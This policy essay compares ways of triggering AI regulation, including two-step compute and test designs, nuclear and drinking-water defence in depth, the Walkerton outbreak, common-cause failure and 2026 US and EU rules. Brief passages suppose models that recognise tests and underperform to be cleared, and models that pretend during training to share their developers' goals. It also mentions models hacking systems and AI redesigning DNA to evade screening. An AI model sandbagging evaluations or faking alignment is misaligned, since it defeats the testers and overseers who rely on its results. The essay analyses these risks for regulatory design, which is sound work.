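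Under a law that covers hazards, arguments would shift to which precautions are reasonable. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a prescribed test. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when regulators don't yet know which precautions work, but they cost more to enforce.

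Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising companies closely and adding more rules as knowledge improves. Their proposal is for frontier developers and explicitly assumes that those developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is plausible for a company with a large legal department, but much less so for a biology start-up with three employees or a student who publishes a fine-tuned model. Regulators also could not supervise everyone closely if the duty covered tens of thousands of people. So the case for principles does not easily extend to a duty that applies to everyone.

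The duty could be lighter where there is less reason to worry. The maker of a model that recommends films might need only ordinary checks, while a laboratory that trains a model on viral genomes might have to consult a specialist before publishing it. Each developer would have to assess the hazard before release and again when new evidence appeared. This would take most developers minutes, but uncertain cases could require expensive legal and scientific advice. Official guidance with worked examples would reduce the cost, though it would also turn the principle partly back into rules.

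The duty needs a standard of knowledge, which brings back the circularity. Developers could avoid a duty limited to dangers they know about by not testing, while a duty covering every danger that later comes to light would punish them for things nobody could have foreseen. The law could instead cover dangers that the developer knew or should have known about, judged by the checks that competent developers of similar models carry out. That works once such checks are common. Until then, officials would face the same difficulty as those applying chemical accident law, who had no agreed practice for reactive hazards against which to judge companies.

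General duties have also done little to help officials find unreported dangers. A general duty for AI would therefore be more useful with a reporting duty like the one for consumer products, which applies even if nobody has been injured. The general duty would give officials a legal basis to act on a warning about a small model, but I don't expect it to make many careless developers start testing.

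### A cheap check, then a test

Heim and Koessler's two-step design, which filters models first by compute and then by tests, can avoid the circularity. Developers of models above the compute threshold must notify the regulator, evaluate the models and take some early precautions, such as protecting the weights. If a model turns out to be harmless, the developer can drop those precautions.

This answers several objections to capability triggers. Most small developers never have to pay for a test. The first step is precise, so a company knows in advance whether it has to test its model. Precautions can start during training, before anyone can prove that the model is dangerous. Officials still have discretion over what counts as a worrying result, but they can publish the tests and the standard beforehand.

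This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the design's savings and costs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and each test costs $200,000. The test detects 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 110 models above the compute threshold, 10 are dangerous. A second proxy, such as training on biological data or on a covered model's outputs, adds 105 models, 5 of them dangerous.

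| Which models developers must test | Total cost | Dangerous, detected | Dangerous, wrongly cleared | Dangerous, never tested | Harmless, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $200 million | 16 | 4 | 0 | 49 |
| The 110 above the compute threshold | $22 million | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| The 215 that meet either proxy | $43 million | 12 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Using compute alone cuts the cost by 89% but halves the number of dangerous models detected. A better test would help only a little, because even a perfect one would miss the 10 of the 20 dangerous models that developers never test. But if models recognised the test and underperformed, so that it detected only 40% of the dangerous ones tested, the compute-only version would find 4 and wrongly clear 6. Those 6 might then lose the precautions they had during training, which is a good reason to keep some basic security in place after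 a negative result, at least for the largest models.

### Models that nobody sends for testing

The two-step design would also miss several of the cases that compute thresholds miss, including distilled models, specialised biological tools and modest models that become more capable when someone uses a lot of computation for each answer. The test might identify all of them as dangerous, but the first step would not select them for testing.

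More proxies would help with some of these problems. A developer usually knows whether it trained a model on another model's answers, or mostly on genetic sequences, so it could easily check both. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would identify widely used models, but only after release. Each added proxy would still misclassify some models. A rule about learning from a covered model would require testing for many students' experiments, unless it also had a minimum size. A rule about biological data would require testing for harmless research tools, and a developer could avoid it by keeping the share of such data just below the legal limit.

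Other dangers arise after the developer has finished building a model. Two models from different companies may be dangerous only when used together, and neither company would have a reason to test the combination. A user may also give an ordinary model sensitive data that its developer never saw. Regulators could not reliably predict either danger from how the models were trained.

Officials could themselves choose some models to test. In the EU, according to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the provider's information is insufficient. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. But choosing models at random would be inefficient. In the invented example, 890 models are below the compute threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. Testing 50 of the 890 at random would cost $10 million and, on average, include about 0.6 dangerous models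 and detect about 0.45.

Tips would help target those tests better. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on other companies' models. Thousands of business customers might notice something worrying in a popular chatbot, but almost nobody could report a biological tool that four people use in one laboratory. The EU's power to evaluate general-purpose models would not cover that tool anyway.

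## How multiple barriers protect, and how they fail together

A law that uses a simple check to select AI models for testing will still miss some dangerous ones, because the check skips some and the test wrongly clears others. Nuclear engineers and water suppliers expect similar failures from every safeguard, so they put several in a row. The added protection depends largely on whether one event can disable several safeguards at once.

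### Five levels in a nuclear plant

A typical water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the outside world: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. These barriers can break, so engineers protect them with successive levels of equipment and procedures, an approach called defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists five levels.

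| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, inspection and testing |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Built-in safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra measures and accident management by staff |
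| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe has a weak spot. Good materials and workmanship should have prevented it. If the pipe starts to leak, instruments may detect the leak in time for operators to shut the reactor down. If the pipe breaks, an emergency cooling system should stop the fuel from melting. If that system fails too, staff may pump in whatever fresh water they can find. And if radioactive material escapes from the containment building, the authorities can tell people nearby to stay indoors or leave.

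Early versions of defence in depth had only the first three levels. Engineers added the other two after studying severe accidents, including the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels.

The advisory group calls the independence of the levels a "key element", because a failure at one level should not spread to the next. Fires, floods and earthquakes are particularly dangerous, since they can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators.

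Engineers can't always provide independent levels of protection. If the steel vessel around a reactor's core suddenly burst, for example, they couldn't rely on any later safeguard. They therefore take several precautions against that one failure, such as choosing better steel, leaving larger safety margins and inspecting the vessel regularly.

### Five barriers for drinking water

Water suppliers use a similar approach. The Walkerton Inquiry's *A Multi-Barrier Approach to Drinking Water Safety*, part of a Canadian public inquiry's report, describes five barriers:

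- protecting the source, so that the untreated water is as clean as possible;
- treating the water, for instance by filtering it and then adding chlorine;
- keeping contaminants out of the pipes, and leaving enough chlorine in the water to disinfect it on its way to the tap;
- monitoring the water, with alarms or automatic shut-offs;
- responding to problems, for instance by telling people to boil their water.

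The inquiry acknowledges that governments usually try to eliminate overlap and duplication, which waste money, but argues that public health needs some duplication because no single barrier works all the time. It adds that each barrier should fail in its own way, so that one failure doesn't cause the others. A food factory relies on the same principle when it roasts peanuts, records the temperature and holds back suspect batches.

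### The Walkerton outbreak

In May 2000 the drinking water in Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people, killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill. Twenty-seven developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, the same kidney complication as in the romaine outbreak. Ontario appointed a judge to investigate, and the *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traced failures in all five barriers.

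Between 8 and 12 May, 134 mm of rain fell on the town and helped carry *E. coli* O157:H7 and another harmful bacterium into Well 5. The bacteria came mainly, and perhaps only, from manure on a nearby farm, whose owner had followed accepted practice. The well drew water from fractured rock only 5 to 8 metres below the surface. Officials recognised that the well was vulnerable when they approved it in 1979 but attached no operating conditions.

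Ontario's guidelines called for enough chlorine to leave 0.5 mg in each litre of water after 15 minutes. The town's operators routinely added less. O'Connor concluded that keeping the chlorine at the required level would have killed more than 99% of the bacteria. But the contamination was probably heavy enough to use up even the normal dose, so someone would also have had to notice that the chlorine was gone and turn off the well.

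Nobody noticed that the water from Well 5 had no chlorine left. The well had no continuous monitor, which could have sounded an alarm and prevented the outbreak. The operators were supposed to measure the chlorine every day, but for more than 20 years they had skipped most of the measurements and invented the results. The foreman, Frank Koebel, skipped the measurement again on 13 May, when bacteria were very probably entering the pipes. The water received no further disinfection before it reached people's homes.

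On 17 May a laboratory told Frank's brother Stan, the general manager, that samples of the town's water contained *E. coli*. When health officials asked him about the water two days later, he said he thought it was "okay". He was trying to hide that he had run a well without a chlorinator, though that well turned out not to be the source of the outbreak. The officials didn't tell residents to boil their water until 21 May. O'Connor estimated that a warning on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

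Two brothers and their small staff added the chlorine, measured it, kept the records, took the samples and answered the health officials' questions. So treatment, monitoring and response, which looked like separate barriers, all depended on the honesty and training of the same few people.

O'Connor blamed the missing monitor on Ontario's environment ministry, not on the operators' misconduct. Since 1994, the province's guidelines had called for continuous monitoring wherever surface water directly influenced a well. This was a hazard-based trigger, and Well 5 met it. But the ministry had no programme to identify which existing wells met it, and its inspectors treated Well 5 as secure in 1995 and 1998. The guidelines were also not legally binding, which O'Connor thought was wrong for something so important.

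Courts later convicted both brothers, and compensation payments exceeded $75 million, according to The Canadian Press' *Some facts about the Walkerton water tragedy*.

The Walkerton Inquiry cites a review of 19 similar outbreaks in six countries. The review counted 35 problems, or nearly two per outbreak: 14 with source water, 8 with treatment, 6 with pipes, 2 with monitoring and 5 with the response. These figures can't show how often the barriers worked, because when a second barrier stopped the contamination, there was no outbreak to review.

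An earlier outbreak, at Bramham in England in 1980, closely resembled Walkerton. A blocked sewer leaked through fractured limestone into a well, and the outbreak affected up to 3,000 people. Customers had complained about the taste of chlorine, so the supplier kept the dose very low. Staff had no equipment to check the chlorine after it left the pump, and they later found that the pump had been sending all of it down the drain.

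### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that a system has three barriers and each one fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one barrier's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the probability that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a flood or a dishonest manager. Each barrier still fails one time in ten overall. The new probability takes four steps to work out:

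1. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and all three barriers then fail.
2. The rest of each barrier's failures, 0.09, happen during the 99% of cases in which the shared cause is absent. In those cases, each barrier fails with probability 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0909.
3. The probability that the shared cause is absent and all three barriers still fail is 0.99 × 0.0909³, or about 0.0007.
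4. The total is 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 0.0107.

The system is nearly eleven times as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested, although no individual barrier has become less reliable. The shared cause accounts for about 93% of the total. Engineers call this kind of event a common-cause failure, and it also limits how much an extra barrier can help:

| Share of each barrier's failures that come from the shared cause | Three barriers | Four barriers |
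|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| One-twentieth | 0.0059 | 0.0051 |
| One-tenth | 0.0107 | 0.0101 |

The table assumes that the shared cause would disable the fourth barrier too. If the barriers are independent, adding the fourth reduces the danger by 90%. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, adding it reduces the danger by only about 6%, whereas halving the shared portion reduces it by about 45%. In Walkerton, a second daily chlorine measurement by the same operators would have added very little protection. An automatic alarm and shut-off would have helped much more, because it would have worked without the operators.

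The shared portion is hard to determine. The IAEA's advisory group lists common-cause effects among the things engineers find difficult to quantify, along with software reliability and an organisation's safety culture. It therefore wants designers to limit such effects from the start, whatever the calculations show.

Independent barriers also make a system easier to assess. Engineers can learn from a few hundred trials whether a barrier fails about one time in ten. If a plant relied on a single barrier that could be allowed to fail no more than one time in a thousand, they would need many thousands of trials to be equally sure.

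### Looking for shared causes

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to look for these connections. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published a standard guide to the method in 2001. A team chooses one accident, identifies the event that could start it and lists the safeguards that might stop it. A safeguard counts only if it could prevent the accident by itself, works independently of the starting event and the other safeguards, and can be tested or audited.

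Suppose a tank's automatic level control fails once every ten years and lets the tank overfill. An alarm alerts an operator to close a valve, and this safeguard fails one time in ten. A separate automatic shut-off also fails one time in ten. The expected frequency of a spill is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

The team then traces each safeguard from the sensor, through the electronics, to the valve or person that has to act. It might find that the alarm and the level control use the same sensor. If that sensor sticks at "half full", the tank overfills and the alarm stays silent. The team can no longer count the alarm as a separate safeguard, so the estimate rises to one spill in 100 years. If the company's limit is one in 1,000 years, the company has to give the alarm its own sensor or add another safeguard.

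The team can easily miss a connection that isn't in the drawings. Two sensors may have separate wiring but come from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may have calibrated both incorrectly. The IAEA's advisory group recommends physical separation to guard against fires and floods, so that one fire can't burn both sets of cables. To guard against mistakes in design or maintenance, it recommends using different kinds of equipment for the same job (diversity).

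Some sets of barriers can't be independent. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the layers of physical security around a nuclear site only detect or delay an intruder, so they all depend on somebody responding. Another fence gives the guards more time to arrive, but no number of fences will stop the intruder if nobody responds.

### Limits for each barrier or for the whole system

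A law can set a standard for each barrier, or set one standard for the result and let the operator decide how to meet it. The United States has tried both for nuclear waste, which it plans to bury deep in rock. Metal containers would hold the waste for a time, and the rock would slow whatever leaked out. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 calls for a system of multiple barriers, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide how to judge them.

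The NRC's general rules of 1983, the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Part 60*, include a section on the performance of "particular barriers". It set three main requirements:

- The containers had to hold the waste almost completely for a period that the NRC would set at between 300 and 1,000 years.
- After that, the yearly release of each radioactive substance could not exceed one part in 100,000 of the amount present 1,000 years after closure.
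- Groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the area around the repository to places where people might come into contact with it.

In 1999, when the NRC proposed different rules for a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, it explained why Part 60 had set separate limits. It said that methods for predicting how a whole repository would perform were "in their infancy" when it wrote Part 60. Most people who commented on the draft of Part 60 had wanted a single overall standard. The NRC thought that such a standard would not give it enough confidence by itself, and that separate limits would provide independent checks that were easy to carry out.

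But in practice, scientists had to estimate the performance of the containers, the release rate and the groundwater's travel time from the same data they used for the whole repository, so an error in the data could affect every estimate. The barriers were also physically connected, because the amount of water affects both how long the containers last and how fast the waste escapes. Technical critics complained that the limits were too rigid and had no clear connection to the overall standard. The NRC conceded that it had never derived the numbers from a particular level of risk.

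The final rule for Yucca Mountain, known as Part 63, took the other approach. The Federal Register's *Disposal of High Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001) limited the radiation dose to a hypothetical person living near the site to 0.15 millisieverts a year for 10,000 years, and also set limits for groundwater. Under the NRC's *Requirements for multiple barriers*, the Department of Energy must identify the important barriers and describe what each can do, including the uncertainties. No barrier has to meet a particular numerical standard, but the repository can't depend entirely on one.

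Suppose groundwater takes 900 years to leave a site, but the containers last 20,000 years. The site would fail the travel-time requirement in Part 60 unless the NRC used its power to adjust the limit. Under Part 63, the site could pass if the rest of the design kept the dose low enough.

Some commenters wanted to keep the separate limits, arguing that relying on a single large calculation was less protective. The NRC replied that estimates for individual barriers were uncertain for many of the same reasons as the overall calculation, and that it knew of no scientific basis for setting a limit for each. It also feared that a fixed limit for one barrier could make the whole repository perform worse by forcing designers to spend money in the wrong place.

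This is a good argument against the old limits, but it also reveals a weakness in the new approach. If scientists have misunderstood how water moves through the mountain, that one mistake may lead them to overestimate how well both the containers and the rock will work, and the overall result will look safer than it should. Part 63 reduces this problem somewhat. The department must test its calculation against other plausible models and consider disruptive events with as little as a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years. It must also work out what would happen if somebody accidentally drilled through a container. The version of the rule in the eCFR, the online federal code, also lets the NRC consider how diverse the barriers are.

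Nevada challenged the approach to barriers in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) and lost. But in the same decision, the D.C. Circuit rejected the 10,000-year limit because the National Academy of Sciences had recommended covering the period of greatest risk. Regulators later extended the period to a million years and allowed a higher dose after the first 10,000. Part 63 was still in the federal code in July 2026, but the government has never built the repository, so neither approach has been tested in practice.

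### How extra safeguards can backfire

Political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that adding safeguards always makes a system safer. He argues that extra safeguards make a system more complicated and can make people less careful. He developed this argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article about guarding nuclear sites.

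One of his examples is an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby as a safeguard against false alarms. If communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber crashed near the base with nuclear weapons on board. None caused a nuclear explosion, but if one had, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment and wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

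Sagan also argues that people do less when they think somebody else is responsible. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 90% of faults. Two equally careful inspectors, working independently, would miss 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). But if each relaxes because of the other and finds only 60%, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), more than the 10% that one careful inspector would miss.

Something similar happened in Walkerton. In 1998 the environment ministry reported that the town's treated water contained *E. coli* and too little chlorine. The utility's commissioners accepted Stan Koebel's promise to fix the problems. The local health inspector filed the report away, assuming that the ministry would follow it up, and the town council left the matter to the commissioners. O'Connor blamed the commissioners but thought the council and the health officials had acted reasonably. The ministry, which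 everyone was relying on, had not scheduled another inspection when the outbreak began more than two years later.

Added protection can also encourage people to take more risks, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. Similarly, the Koebels saw little harm in using less chlorine because they believed that the town's untreated groundwater was safe, and often drank it themselves.

Sagan's evidence is largely case histories, which show that extra safeguards can backfire but not how often. They therefore don't justify relying on a single barrier, but they do suggest that officials should check each safeguard as if the others did not exist. The IAEA's advisory group similarly says that having other elements of protection does not by itself justify running a plant with one missing. In Walkerton, a thorough review of the daily chlorine records would have revealed the invented measurements,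 but the ministry had never told its inspectors to do one.

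## AI law with a separate trigger at each stage

Someone who wants to use AI to make a pathogen depends on several other people. A developer has to train a capable model and then release it or fail to guard it, a supplier has to sell the DNA, and health services have to be too slow to contain the outbreak. Lawmakers could put a barrier with its own trigger at each stage, so that a hazard that gets past one barrier might still meet another.

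### Rules and promises as of December 2026

Every stage now has some rule or promise, but most of the binding AI rules apply only to developers of very large models. The voluntary commitments in the table come mainly from three sources. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the federal government access to their models before release. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

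| Stage | Binding rules | Voluntary commitments | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | EU rules above 10^25 operations; California's act above 10^26, and New York's and Illinois's from 1 January 2027 | Accord: monitor models during training | Distilled models and specialised biological tools |
| Securing the weights | EU providers of systemic-risk models; large frontier developers in California, under frameworks they write themselves | Seoul commitments on security | No common standard; no duty on people who hold copies |
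| Internal use | Risk summaries from large frontier developers in California; probably the EU act | Accord: monitor models in use | Developers judge for themselves what counts as "extensive" use |
| Release | Transparency reports in California; evaluation and risk reduction in the EU | Early access for federal testers | No state requires approval before release |
| Use by others | EU high-risk rules from December 2027; DNA screening for buyers with US federal research money, in stages until October 2027 | Screening of other DNA orders by some suppliers | People who remove a model's safeguards; privately funded DNA buyers |
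| Incident response | Reports to officials in California and the EU, and in New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Accord: fix problems and tell the board | Many near misses; models below the thresholds |
| Protection of likely targets | Rules for particular industries, such as DORA for EU finance | Not part of the accord | No duties on hospitals or utilities in any of the four frontier AI laws |

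### The White House accord

The six signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Their one-page accord has four layers, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor who assesses them independently;
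- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord refers to frontier models but sets no compute threshold, and its promises start before a model is released. It commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording describes the Hugging Face intrusion better than any incident category in California's SB 53 does.

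But the accord is voluntary, and it suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Each company runs the first two layers, hires the auditor and designates the board committee. If the engineers who run the controls mislead the internal team, they may well mislead the committee too.

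Federal testing before release is also voluntary. By June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. In a 9 September letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a coalition urged President Trump to release the still-confidential framework for these evaluations.

The government has intervened more forcefully at least once. On 12 June, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An order that names specific models doesn't need a compute threshold, but officials have to know which models to name.

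### California's auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a category called "independent verification organizations" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria auditors have to meet to qualify, and must write procedures for suspending an auditor over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. An auditor may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

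AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. They must not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

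Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo audits. SB 813 says so, and the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so that act only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. California will therefore regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. Illinois does require audits, but they start in 2028, a year before California's registration requirement.

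SB 813 has an unusually broad scope. Its definition of AI contains no compute threshold, so a small biotechnology company could hire one of the new organisations to assess a virus-design tool. But a careless company is unlikely to ask for an assessment.

### DNA synthesis screening

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a supplier a text file of genetic letters. Many suppliers check the file for sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This barrier works whether the customer got the design from a frontier model, a small biological tool or a textbook, because the supplier examines the order rather than the model.

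Until recently, the screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States depended on suppliers' goodwill. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Suppliers that screen pay for the work, sometimes turn customers away, and may lose orders to suppliers that don't.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy with penalties, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must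 also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

The trigger is the buyer's funding, so a privately funded laboratory can still use a supplier that screens nothing. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes other gaps identified by American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new synthesisers, not the many already in laboratories, and applies only in the United States.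 The geographic gap may partly close if foreign suppliers adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, as Hopkins (2026) suggests they might in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

DNA screening also involves the choice that chemical accident law faced, between covering a list and covering a property. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October the federal standard would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, officials had not issued guidance on how to do this. The November policy replaced the earlier framework and made NIST responsible for the list and the algorithm that identify sequences of concern.

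Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Compulsory screening would cost AI companies little, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, and their companies would pay for it.

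Partial coverage protects less than the percentage suggests. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers. If 80% did, a buyer choosing at random would have a one-in-five chance of reaching a supplier that didn't, but a terrorist would look for one. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want published information to leave enough uncertainty that nobody can easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

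Gronvall regards screening as one measure among many, because people can alter an organism without ordering its DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would help in a pandemic of any origin and don't need a trigger based on AI.

### Whether the layers are independent

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three triggers misses a fifth of hazardous systems. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given hazardous system is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. If the triggers are identical, they all miss the same systems, and a fifth still get through.

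| Triggers (invented numbers) | Hazardous systems missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One trigger | 200 |
| Three copies of it | 200 |
| Two copies and one independent trigger | 40 |
| Three independent triggers | 8 |

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are close to the second row. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy", and they have tried different deadlines and audit rules. But all three use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model that falls below it in one state falls below it in the others, and an error in the threshold would affect all three.

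The EU's threshold also measures training compute, but it is lower and so covers more models. Any model above 10^26 operations is also above 10^25, so the European threshold already covers every model sold on both continents that the American ones cover. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is below all four thresholds, though the Commission can still designate it individually.

Triggers that look different can also overlap, because compute, revenue and research spending all rise with the size of the company. The start-up that distils a dangerous model for $40 million would probably fall below a threshold set for large companies on any of the three measures. If each trigger missed a fifth of cases, a law that combined all three would therefore miss far more than the 1 in 125 expected if the misses were independent.

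The layers share another weakness. Most of the duties rest on the developer's own account of its model, so one bad test can weaken several safeguards even if nobody lies. Suppose a large frontier developer tests a new model for knowledge of nerve agents. Its staff word their requests badly and conclude that the model knows very little. The company's framework requires stronger protection of the weights only above a certain level of capability, so the company leaves its security unchanged. It tells the state in its confidential summary that internal use carries little risk, and it tells the public much the same in its transparency report. An auditor then checks whether the company followed its framework and finds that it did.

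SB 53 deliberately relies on developers in this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so the act lets them design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check their claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

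Information from sources other than the developer would help. Federal testers who wrote their own questions might have discovered what the model knew about nerve agents. An employee who doubted the test could warn the authorities, and SB 53 would protect that person from retaliation. A data centre operator can see how many chips a customer is using without asking how large its model is. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have put duties on companies that supply computing power, but California and New York now put duties only on developers.

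DNA screening is among the most independent of the barriers, but AI could weaken it. Most screening compares an order with databases of known threats, and Gammack warns that AI may redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function without resembling anything in them. AI may also help someone divide a design into parts that look harmless separately. The model that creates the danger could then also defeat the screening. NIST's duties under the new policy depend on available funding, and CAISI, which tests models before release, is part of NIST, so one budget cut could weaken both screening and model testing.

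### Technical safety methods that fail together

Developers also use several technical methods to make a model behave safely, and these may share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend it shares its developers' goals. Another is that AI capabilities improve so suddenly that the people or programs supervising a model can no longer judge its work.

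The three cheapest methods, which developers can easily add to existing training, share almost all of their weaknesses. All three depend on feedback from people or other models, and on the same basic training process. Methods with different weaknesses exist, but some would produce less capable models or cost much more, and developers have not shown that all of them work on the most advanced systems.

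Dung and Mai based their comparison on reasoning and published research, and did not measure how often the methods fail together. They call it exploratory and accept that both lists are incomplete. They also left out safety testing and monitoring of finished models, which may fail for different reasons. Still, the pattern is a warning to anyone drafting a duty to use "several" safeguards, since a developer could comply by choosing three that fail together.

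### Costs of adding layers

The obvious objection to separate triggers is the expense. A company that sells a large model in California, New York, Illinois and Europe will soon have to file four sets of reports. The three states reduced the expense by sharing definitions. Companies find this the most convenient feature of the laws, but it also makes the laws fail together. SB 813 tries to save money by telling the agency to accept, where practicable, existing reports and audits that already meet its requirements. Reusing a sound report is sensible, but reuse also carries any mistake into the next layer.

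More layers can also blur responsibility. An AI developer might put less effort into filtering dangerous biology because DNA suppliers screen their orders, while a supplier might screen less carefully because the big chatbots refuse to help. Officials in Walkerton made a similar mistake when they relied on one another to keep the town's water safe. Legislators can reduce the problem by giving each party a duty that applies even if everyone else has done their job. The DNA policy imposes this kind of duty fairly firmly, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. SB 813 also makes it harder for a developer to avoid responsibility by pointing to an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case.

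A third worry is false confidence, which was one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. After the accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that its controls and audits "should give people more confidence" in the technology. Whether they deserve that confidence depends on how different the layers are, and that is hard to judge from a list. California's agency will have to publish a notice that its criteria for auditors are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a company's customers may not read it.

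These objections are strongest against a large number of similar layers. A legislature can get more protection from a few layers if their triggers differ. In the invented example, one trigger misses 200 of 1,000 hazardous systems, and adding a copy of it still leaves 200. Adding a much worse trigger instead, one that independently misses half of all hazardous systems, would reduce the number to 100. Dung and Mai argue the same about research: a method with unusual weaknesses is often worth more than a more reliable one that resembles those already in use.

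On that reasoning, merging the three state laws into one federal law with the same threshold would lose little coverage and save some paperwork. Pre-emption would do more damage if it also stopped a state from trying a different trigger. A small set of layers might be one law for the largest developers, DNA screening for every buyer, and security duties for hospitals and utilities. The three groups would rely on different facts, and each could know what it had to do.

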